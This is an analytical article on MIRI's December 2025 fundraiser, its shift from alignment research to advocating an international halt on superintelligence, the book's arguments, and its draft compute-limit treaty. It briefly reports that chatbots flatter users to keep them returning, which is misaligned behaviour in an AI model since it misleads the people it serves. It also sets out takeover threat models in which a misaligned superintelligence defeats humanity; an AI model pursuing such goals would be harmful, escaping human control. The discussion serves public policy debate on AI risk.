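# MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser and Its Priorities after "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

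## From alignment research to a public warning, 2020 to November 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including science, strategy and persuasion. For most of its history, it worked instead on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and hoped to solve it before anyone built a superintelligence. Its best-known figures are co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, president Nate Soares, and Malo Bourgon, chief executive since 2023. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. That December, MIRI asked donors for $6 million in its first fundraiser in six years.

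MIRI had changed direction before. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky assumed at the time that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Within about three years he decided this was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next few years on the mathematical foundations of alignment. In 2017, worried that powerful AI might arrive fairly soon, it added a programme that involved more engineering, and it kept most of that work unpublished.

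### Giving up on a technical fix

Almost all modern AI is trained by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network step by step until the network performs well. The 2017 programme sought a different foundation, one that would let engineers build a capable AI whose thinking they could follow. In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep their main efforts there. He was not sure whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He also argued that if alignment researchers are working to a deadline, they should abandon a line of work that moves too slowly. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the programme. MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment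 proposals from other groups.

MIRI then spent two years searching for a new approach. In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a post, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Jakub Kraus (2025) begins with that post in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, his review of the book for the website Lawfare, and finds that Yudkowsky's pessimism has changed little since.

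MIRI's view of the public changed in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, which made a technical solution in time look even less likely. But people outside the field were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday.

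In January 2024 Bourgon set out MIRI's new priorities, with policy first. MIRI would try to make the major governments more likely to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understands such systems far better and can keep reckless actors from getting them. Communication came second and would serve that aim. Research came third, and Bourgon doubted that alignment work would succeed unless policy first gave it more time. He wrote that such policy efforts were very unlikely to save anyone, but that every other plan he knew of looked worse.

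One MIRI colleague disagreed in a footnote to the same document, arguing that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium and long term, and that technical arguments aimed at government scientists and AI companies would do more good than philosophical ones aimed at the public. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and argument, was harsher, predicting that MIRI would win little political influence and would only discourage people from technical work. Both worried that MIRI, which had hired for mathematics, was poorly suited to politics.

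In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI defined its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It expected the ordinary legislative process to weaken any serious bill until it was useless, and thought legislators would pass strong enough laws only if they believed that the alternative would kill them and their children. Friendly advisers had urged MIRI to protect its credibility by being more diplomatic. It declined because many other groups were already doing that, often while privately agreeing with MIRI. It also thought that audiences had grown numb to political manoeuvre, and that such a large demand needed a full explanation. MIRI accepted that some people would discount its views or stop inviting it. As a fallback, it asked governments and AI companies to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects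 if they later decided to.

The plan left protests and demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to others. MIRI chose to start with durable material, including a short book for general readers and a detailed online companion. Alongside its communications staff, MIRI had begun a technical governance programme, which became a research team studying how states could agree on a halt, verify that others are complying, and enforce it.

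### Six years without asking for money

MIRI could abandon its main research programme without immediately going back to its donors to explain, because it had received very large gifts just as that research was failing. In April 2020 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy awarded it $7.7 million over two years, which MIRI (2020) called its largest grant to date. A year later, MIRI reported two more gifts in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). An anonymous cryptocurrency investor had given $15.6 million, on terms that let MIRI spend up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024 and released the remaining $5.6 million in 2025. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had given $4.4 million.

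The three total about $27.7 million, enough to cover more than three and a half years of spending even at the 2020 rate of $7.7 million a year, the highest of the period. MIRI scaled back its alignment research, and its spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022.

MIRI planned a fundraiser for 2024 but cancelled it. Late that year, it expected to finish with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years of planned spending and slightly above its two-year target. Its projected costs for the year, $5.6 million, were lower than forecast, and its investments had done well in the stock market. One Forum reader complained that the announcement said little about MIRI's work that year. A member of the communications team agreed, explained that much of the year had gone into hiring and preparation, and thought it reasonable for donors to wait for a full fundraiser.

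The money that supported MIRI during its change of strategy came from people who had donated before the change. MIRI knew this was a weakness and said it could not tell how many backers of its alignment research would also pay for campaigning. By the end of 2024, it had not yet asked them in a formal appeal.

### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their case by claiming that superintelligence can be built and that companies are trying to build it. They don't predict when it will be built. They argue that nothing in physics limits machine minds to the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a shorter statement of the same position, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch and within three days played it better than any human.

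The book's most widely repeated phrase is that AIs are "grown, not crafted". Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it misbehaves they can look for the faulty line. To make a language model, engineers set up billions of numbers in a repetitive structure and run a fairly simple procedure that adjusts them over trillions of words of text. The finished numbers determine what the model does, but nobody can read 500 billion of them and predict its behaviour. According to Kraus, the book compares the engineers to parents, who know how to make a child but have hardly any idea how its DNA turns into behaviour. This makes alignment harder because the engineers have no place to write in a goal and no reliable way to check which goal the model has. They can reward good behaviour and hope that the right motive lies behind it.

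*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that training an AI to succeed also produces something like wanting, which need not involve feelings. The chess program Stockfish, for example, defends its queen and sets traps as if it wanted to win, because playing that way wins games. The book predicts that an AI able to carry out long, difficult projects will pursue its goals with the same persistence.

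The system's goals will probably be the wrong ones. Evolution selected humans for surviving and reproducing, but humans ended up craving ice cream. In the same way, training that selects for helpful behaviour could leave a system with odd goals that produce such behaviour during training but not in new circumstances. Very few such goals would be best served by keeping people alive.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence and get no second attempt. A superintelligence would think far faster than people, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that nobody had foreseen. The book compares the conflict to cavalry of 1825 meeting a modern army. It compares alignment to building a space probe, because some faults show only after launch, when nobody can reach the probe to repair it.

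From this they conclude that everyone must stop. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and in November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a draft international agreement along these lines. The book says flatly that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, but in an interview with Yascha Mounk, Soares called this the most likely outcome.

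### An old conclusion and a new technology

In September 2025 Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, asked in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, why Yudkowsky's conclusion had stayed the same when the technology had changed. In the 2000s Yudkowsky imagined AI as hand-written code and doubted that neural networks would amount to much. He expected a superintelligence's values to shift violently as it improved itself and to end up alien. The book reaches the same conclusion from the opposite premise, that nobody writes the code. Collier pointed out that if the older argument still holds, the way today's systems are made is irrelevant, and it is odd to spend a chapter on it.

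Growing an AI might even help, because the most capable systems learn from human writing, which is full of human values and habits of thought. Their failures so far have also been easy to understand. For example, chatbots flatter their users because flattery keeps people coming back. Collier agreed that the techniques that keep today's chatbots civil may not work on much stronger systems, but thought the book should mention that they exist, since it bases its warnings on current models.

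Duncan Sabien of MIRI replied in December under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of its fundraising appeal, stressing that he could not speak for Yudkowsky. He wrote that the argument had never depended on whether AI was written by hand or built with neural networks. He argued that any system able to do what people want from superintelligence, such as ending wars or reaching the stars, would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and that it is far easier to build one that does not care about human beings than one that does. This would be true even if engineers understood every part, he wrote, and growing the system rather than writing it by hand only makes the problem worse. He compared Yudkowsky, who had guessed wrong about methods, to a spectator who wrongly predicts every move in the middle of a chess game against Stockfish but still knows who will win.

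This is a fair explanation of how a conclusion can outlast the technology that first suggested it. It is also a concession, because if hand-built AI would be nearly as deadly, "grown, not crafted" is an aggravating factor and the case rests mainly on the claim that caring systems are a tiny fraction of capable ones. Another participant in the thread objected that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "will kill everyone", and that getting from one to the other takes detailed knowledge of how real systems work. Sabien saw no conflict between the two claims. He did not argue the point about human text in the thread, but referred readers to the book and its online supplement.

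The other disputed premise is that humanity gets only one attempt. Collier argued that the book's case depends on a sharp break between the AIs people can safely study and the first one that could defeat them, and that the book barely defends this idea. Yudkowsky told Collier that his case does not depend on a fast takeoff. After *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, Collier withdrew the review's most extreme wording but stood by the point about a break. Kraus has the same doubt. Without such a break, each generation of AI could help make the next one safer.

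Kraus also found the response to AI in the book's long fictional scenario too passive. An AI able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, faces no real safety testing or meaningful regulation. Kraus thought this was already unrealistic in 2025, and argued that job losses, deepfake scams or bioterrorism along the way could alarm the public and push governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this, arguing in their online supplement that humanity responds poorly to shocks.

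### How the book was received

The book came out on 16 September 2025. It reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and *The New Yorker* put it among the best books of the year so far. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded an early rank of number 8 in nonfiction on Apple Books and an average rating of 4.3 out of 5 on Goodreads.

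MIRI had gathered endorsements for the book from well beyond its usual circle. Before publication, it listed the security expert Bruce Schneier, the economist Ben Bernanke, the biologist George Church and the retired general Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, also gave a blurb. The public figures who backed the book ranged politically from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon.

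Reviewers were divided. *The Guardian* made the book a book of the day, while Adam Becker in *The Atlantic* judged its authors earnest but simply wrong. *The Spectator*'s editions published both favorable and unfavorable views within a month. Paul Wood urged readers to consider the argument while they still could, and the subheading of *The end is nigh* (2025) later dismissed the book as "third-rate sci-fi" with weak technical and geopolitical analysis. Transformer's *Book Review* was more mixed, hoping the book would be a wake-up call but finding it a chore to read.

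Sales and reviews are on the public record, but the evidence of the book's effect on politics comes mostly from MIRI. In its December appeal, MIRI (2025) reported that interviews with the authors had drawn millions of views, that strangers and friends seemed more aware of the danger, and that talks with policymakers felt more productive than a year earlier. It also reported that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. These reports may all be accurate, but politicians are often polite to authors, and people who seek out MIRI are a poor sample of the public. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. It did not name the members of Congress or cite any bill or vote that had followed from those conversations.

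## What MIRI told donors it would do, December 2025

MIRI told donors that the leading AI companies are openly racing to build superintelligence, that the world needs to stop them, and that this will take international coordination because a pause in one country would not last. A month earlier, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) had estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce a pause elsewhere, the paper estimated that someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

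MIRI had two teams working on this. The communications team would warn people, and the governance team would work out what governments could do and draft a treaty. MIRI also still did a little alignment research, which the appeal mentioned only briefly.

### Communications: helping other people raise the alarm

The communications team had roughly seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and had recently spent most of its effort on the book. In 2026 the team planned to produce less new material, respond more to the news, and use its existing material to help people who were warning their own audiences. MIRI had the impression that people take the danger more seriously when they hear about it from a source they already trust.

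MIRI wanted to fill three roles. The first was to follow developments in AI and the public reaction to them, and coordinate MIRI's response. The second was to measure which arguments and formats work. The third was to manage relations with allied organisations, safety teams at the AI companies, and journalists. MIRI did not yet know whether it would hire one or two people or many more, partly because that depended on funding.

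The measurement job should have interested donors most, because MIRI had built a year of outreach around a book and was still looking for someone to find out whether such work changes minds.

### Governance: from broad questions to bills

The Technical Governance Team had so far studied broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the compute that matters for frontier AI. In the appeal, MIRI promised to turn the answers into "concrete, tractable, shovel-ready packages" for politicians. Its main example was chip monitoring. A legislator who wants to monitor AI chips needs to know which bills could come next and what each would sacrifice. They also need to know how close engineers are to a tamper-proof way of checking what a chip is doing, and what law would make chip owners use it.

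For this MIRI wanted people with policy experience, researchers, and writers who could make technical material readable. It also wanted more spokespeople, since Bourgon, Soares and the governance researchers had handled most of the meetings with policymakers themselves. It cited two recent invitations as signs of demand, though these show only that officials will listen to MIRI, not that they agree with it. Bourgon was to testify to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Aaron Scher, a researcher, was to speak about verification to the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. The team had also taken part in the working groups on the EU's code of practice for AI.

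Much of the team's work follows a May 2025 agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which lists about 400 research questions and sorts most of them under four possible futures. Barnett and Scher favour "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries first build the off-switch that MIRI asked for in 2024 and later use it. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and takes control of its development worldwide. "Light-Touch" continues roughly the present arrangement, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. Under "Threat of Sabotage", progress is slow because rival states threaten to wreck each other's projects.

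Barnett and Scher rated the halt low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for a lasting bad outcome such as a global dictatorship. Each of the other futures scored high on at least one of these four risks. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. They conceded that a halt would be difficult to implement and is not a complete strategy.

### From treaty draft to draft agreement

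The team wrote its first treaty text because people kept asking for one. According to MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, those people included members of both houses of Congress who wanted to know what legislation would help. Shortly before the book came out, Scher presented the text as work in progress in a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* MIRI then put the draft on the book's website and warned readers that its staff were not policy experts and might have made foolish mistakes.

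The November version keeps the same limits on training but would be governed very differently. MIRI's earlier *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create a global agency under a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. Most decisions would need only a majority. In the November version, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto. The earlier agency would also have kept details of declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, whereas the new technical body would share everything it learns with both governments. Scher and colleagues argued that the agreement has to reflect which countries hold power, and that a small council can change the rules faster.

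### How the agreement would work

Any state could join, and the two founders would press all other states to join. Members would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in their territory build it. Because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to build superintelligence, they would also ban activities that bring it materially closer.

The main limits are on compute, measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Members could train a model with up to 10²² operations without telling anyone. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ they would need permission, and above 10²⁴ training would be illegal. Further training of existing models would be illegal above 10²³. Many of those models are freely available and nobody can recall them, but this limit could still prevent large improvements to them. The technical body could make exceptions for things like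 medical software and self-driving cars.

Suppose a company wants to train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese system that was near the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That is three times the legal maximum, so the company cuts its plan to 5 × 10²³ operations. An H100, a common NVIDIA AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second under realistic but optimistic assumptions, so a thousand of them would finish the job in about six days. The company would first have to report its code, its data and its estimate of the total operations. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing and check that it used only methods from an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if it saw something worrying.

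The company might instead try to train in secret on 16 H100s, the most that the agreement lets anyone keep unmonitored. It would pass the reporting threshold in about a week, but it would need a year to finish and two years to reach the level of the outright ban. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because training would be this slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would come near the limit. The limit is still twice the number that Yudkowsky and Soares gave in the book as clearly safe.

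Within 120 days, each member would have to register every larger cluster and move it into a monitored facility, unless it was already in a suitable one. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The researchers think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan, for example, produces around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

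Inspectors would then need to distinguish training from ordinary use of existing models, which would remain legal. They could use cameras, power readings and spot checks in which they rerun a declared job. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Any chips they could not verify would have to stay switched off.

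The agreement also restricts research into more capable general AI, cheaper ways of training it, and better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. To check compliance, the technical body could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, while members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, few enough to make such monitoring plausible.

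A member that suspects cheating could request an inspection at 24 hours' notice. But the council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run independent checks with their intelligence services, and by forbidding members to obstruct or hide from such monitoring.

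Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and why, and stop once the danger was over. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

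### Would China sign?

Scher and colleagues admitted that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expected this to change if leaders understood the danger. MIRI later gathered evidence about the Chinese side in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo published in April and updated in October. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control". In September China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, and asked whether the technology might escape human control. China's ambassador to the UN had said in 2023 that mankind must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments".

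These statements are good evidence that senior Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, at least in public, but much weaker evidence that China would sign this agreement. None of the officials in the memo proposes a halt or offers to admit American inspectors to Chinese data centres. Some of the scientists go further. Yi Zeng, who helps lead China's AI safety institute, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. But Chinese officials repeatedly ask for rules made within the United Nations, and MIRI's November draft moved away from that model towards a two-member council.

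The two governments also have little practice negotiating about AI. When they met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. They have since announced they will resume talks, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing still has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, and that Washington's new evaluation process is voluntary and incomplete.

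MIRI doesn't expect the two countries to adopt the whole agreement at once. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual route that starts with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Hotlines and advance notice of large training runs would follow, with binding limits later.

Washington may be harder to persuade than Beijing because the agreement would give up America's lead in AI, a drawback that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that no one benefits from winning a race to build something that kills the winner. That is a strong reason to sign for a government that already believes it, but not for one that thinks its own companies can control a superintelligence and so has good reason to keep building.

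### Do limits on compute leak?

A limit on compute holds back AI only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues assumed that, without restrictions on research, the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 H100s could train it in a week without reporting it to inspectors.

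It could happen much sooner. A month after the draft appeared, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall for models released between 2023 and 2025, counting the extra training that companies do after the first stage. At that rate, the same hundredfold fall would take 13 to 20 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the fall lower, at several times a year, possibly ten or more, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates of about three or four times a year.

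New data in November 2026 made the problem look more urgent. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

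Loss falls when companies use more compute as well as when they find better methods, so this does not show that methods are improving seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks that greater efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If gw is right, the pace may not last. The sudden jump would still be awkward for the agreement, because Scher and colleagues particularly feared jumps that give inspectors little warning.

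Their main defence is the restriction on research, which is meant to stop methods from improving. The technical body would also test new models, and if progress continued anyway, its head could lower the limits immediately for 30 days. But the limits cannot keep falling, because they would eventually cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

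Regulators could base the limit on loss instead, which would account for better methods as well as more compute. Pachocki proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss also reflects only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A loss limit might supplement a compute limit but could hardly replace it.

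Another weakness is that the agreement lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues allowed this because, in August 2025, they saw no clear sign that these models could do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. Once AIs can do a large share of AI research, inspectors would also have to police how people use them, and the team does not know how hard that would be. The team thought its plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. It warned that delay could undermine the plan, and a year of fast progress has made that warning more serious.

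### The dangers of enforcement

Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea. They defend this ban as narrow and point out that the United States has treated nuclear weapons research as secret by default since 1946. American courts have never settled whether that secrecy rule is constitutional, and AI research is far more widespread and useful than bomb design was. The technical body could also widen the ban as the field changed, unless the United States or China objected. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

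An agency that tracks chips and questions scientists could also serve an authoritarian government. The team replies that the present course is worse, because the people who controlled an obedient superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten, could hold power permanently. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would start now and the benefit would come much later, if at all.

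Military force is the most serious danger. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, and argue that clear rules would deter reckless states and make abuse less likely. But the agreement lets a single member attack on evidence it considers credible, and the council reviews the decision only afterwards. Barnett and Scher had rated the risk of war as high if states hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage, and low under a halt, but the halt ultimately depends on the same threat. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as an act of aggression, but that promise wouldn't bind a nuclear-armed country outside the agreement.

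## The budget, the target and the money raised, December 2025 to June 2026

MIRI set its $6 million target to meet its goal of keeping two years of expected spending in reserve. In December 2025, it expected to end the year with $10 million, after spending about $7.1 million that year. Its median projection for 2026 spending was $8 million, so a two-year reserve required $16 million, $6 million more than it expected to have. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on grants, had offered to match the first $1.6 million from other donors, so those donors needed to give $4.4 million for MIRI to reach the target.

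Under this rule, every extra dollar of yearly spending adds two dollars to the reserves MIRI wants. If it had planned to spend $7.1 million again in 2026, it would have needed $14.2 million in reserves and asked for $4.2 million. The other $1.8 million of the target came from planned growth. MIRI was very unsure how much it would grow, and thought spending might pass $10 million a year. Together with its existing reserves, its stretch target of $10 million would have covered two years at about that rate.

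MIRI was in no immediate danger of running out of money, as its $10 million in reserves would have lasted 15 months at the projected rate of spending. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) had reported similar reserves, enough for 1.2 to 1.4 years. But MIRI's reserves were shrinking quickly. A year earlier, it had expected to hold $16 million.

The 2026 budget had three roughly equal parts. Outreach, which included the communications team, would get $3.2 million, with $1.2 million for programmes and the rest for staff. Operations would get $2.6 million. Research, which included most of the governance work, would get $2.3 million, nearly all of it for staff. New hires would add $0.6 million to $1 million, which accounted for most of the increase over 2025. The median projection exceeded MIRI's 2020 peak of $7.7 million.

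The book would not help pay for this. Yudkowsky and Soares had warned before publication that they would never "see a dime" unless it sold far better than they expected. MIRI reported that by December, producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it had brought in.

### A slow month and a late rush

The appeal went badly for most of December. Partway through the month, a LessWrong reader calculated that donors had given only about $273,000 and projected a total of $368,000 by New Year's Eve. At that rate, MIRI would have lost more than $1.2 million of the matching grant. Other readers wondered why MIRI was not promoting the fundraiser harder.

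About 350 donors gave $1,802,437, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). They gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 in the last seven days, including $582,427 on 31 December. These gifts secured the whole match and brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57 percent of the target. MIRI noted that cryptocurrency prices had been falling for much of the last quarter of 2025, which may have held back donors who had been generous in earlier booms.

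The same announcement gives two totals, $3,402,437 and $3,409,437. The first is the sum of the figures printed beside it, $1,802,437 from donors and a $1,600,000 match. The second is probably more exact, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the award as $1,607,000, and adding that to the donations gives exactly $3,409,437.

MIRI counted 155 returning donors, who gave 62 percent of the money (about $1.1 million), and 195 new donors, who gave 38 percent. Returning donors gave an average of about $7,200 each, and new donors about $3,500. These averages are a poor guide to the typical gift, because about 50 people gave roughly $5,000 or more and MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person. More than half of the donors were new, and the returning donors gave even though MIRI had largely stopped doing the work they first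 funded.

### Was it a record?

MIRI called this its largest fundraiser ever, which is true if the matching grants are counted. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reported that it raised $2,504,625 at the end of 2017. MIRI (2017) said the running total included money from a matching challenge, in which three professional poker players gave $300,000. Without the matching grants, donors gave about $2.2 million in 2017 and $1.8 million in 2025.

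| Fundraiser | Total | Matching money included | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2,504,625 | $300,000 | 358 |
| 2018 | $951,817 | about $350,000 | 348 |
| 2019 | $601,120 | at least $46,000 | 259 |
| 2025 | about $3.4 million | $1.6 million | about 350 |

The 2017 result owed a lot to a cryptocurrency boom. Two thirds of the money came in cryptocurrency, including $763,970 from Buterin. The 2018 and 2019 appeals are a better guide to what MIRI could raise in an ordinary December. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) attributes about 37 percent of the 2018 total to matching, which leaves about $600,000 from donors, and the 2019 appeal brought in slightly less. Donors gave about three times as much in 2025 as in either of those years, after six years without an appeal and a complete change of strategy, so the result was better than the missed target suggests.

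### What the match changed

A matching grant makes each donor's gift go further only if the funder would otherwise have kept the money or spent it elsewhere. An employee of the Survival and Flourishing Fund wrote on LessWrong that any part of the grant MIRI failed to match would go back to Tallinn. On Christmas Day donors were about $1.1 million short of the full match, so their later gifts together released that much of Tallinn's money.

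It is harder to say whether the last donors made a difference. On the final count, donations exceeded the match by about $195,000, so most individual donors could have given nothing without reducing the matching funds MIRI received. But the fund normally counts only money that arrives before the deadline, and MIRI's first count in January was just over $1.6 million. MIRI later added cheques posted in December, employers' contributions and other late payments, so the margin on New Year's Eve was probably very small.

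MIRI had chosen this risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes matching as optional for applicants, who also pick the matching rate and the deadline. MIRI took the earliest deadline on offer, although it could have had until September 2026.

Without the match, the fund would probably have given MIRI somewhat less. The fund's recommenders, who are outside evaluators, estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at every level of funding. If an applicant accepts a match, the fund's software calculates how much outside money the match should attract and scales up the recommenders' estimates. For instance, if outside money makes a grant look one and a half times as valuable, every estimate for that applicant rises by half and the software recommends a larger award.

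The employee guessed that in this round MIRI would have received "less, but not a lot less" without asking for a match. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which simulated a bigger budget, provides some support for this. With another $15 million to distribute, the fund would have recommended only $160,000 more for MIRI, about 1 percent of the extra money, although MIRI had received nearly 5 percent of the original round. The recommenders evidently saw much less value in giving MIRI more than about $1.6 million, so a moderate increase in their estimates would not have changed the award much. If so, MIRI risked a grant it could mostly have had without conditions, in the hope that the match would attract other donors.

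The recommenders may not have intended exactly this outcome. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender in the 2026 round called how the fund carries out matching "a mess" and guessed that most recommenders did not really understand it. Bourgon and Soares were both recommenders in the 2025 round, which also raises a question of independence. But they sat on the six-member main track, which recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. The other $1,561,000 came from a separate three-person track on freedom that included Mowshowitz.

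### What MIRI owes its donors

While the appeal was running, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked MIRI for a list of its outputs and its budgets over several years. The commenter understood that MIRI had kept most of its work secret for fear of helping others build dangerous AI. The commenter thought this secrecy might be reasonable when approaching a few rich donors, but was a poor way to ask the public for large sums. The commenter suggested that even for secret projects, MIRI could say how many hours they took and whether they were still going.

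Sabien replied that secrecy was not the reason for the missing lists. MIRI wanted to be free to try many odd things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one in detail. It was looking for donors who would accept many failures for an occasional "home run". He wrote that donors who wanted to buy a known product should give MIRI less, and that he did not think their hesitation was unreasonable.

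The commenter was not satisfied, and argued that many charities, including the research group Rethink Priorities and the Clean Air Task Force, change direction or take on unusual projects and still have to tell donors what worked, what failed and what it cost. The commenter asked which of MIRI's projects had been major successes and how MIRI knew.

Sabien then gave his own assessment of MIRI's record. He counted the early mathematical work on alignment and the book as clear successes. He thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. He had noticed that projects need an owner with a clear and ambitious vision, that small, well-defined projects succeed more often, and that MIRI's estimates of its own chances seem fairly accurate. He could not offer outsiders a way to judge future projects from past ones, because MIRI meant to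 try things it had never tried.

The commenter had the stronger argument. A charity can make long-shot bets and still report afterwards what each one cost. Donors who like such bets have the most use for that information, since they need to know whether the occasional success justifies the money spent on the failures. Sabien named a failure but did not say what it cost, and he listed none of the estimates he thought had been accurate. MIRI's published budget divides the money by department, so it does not show what each bet cost either.

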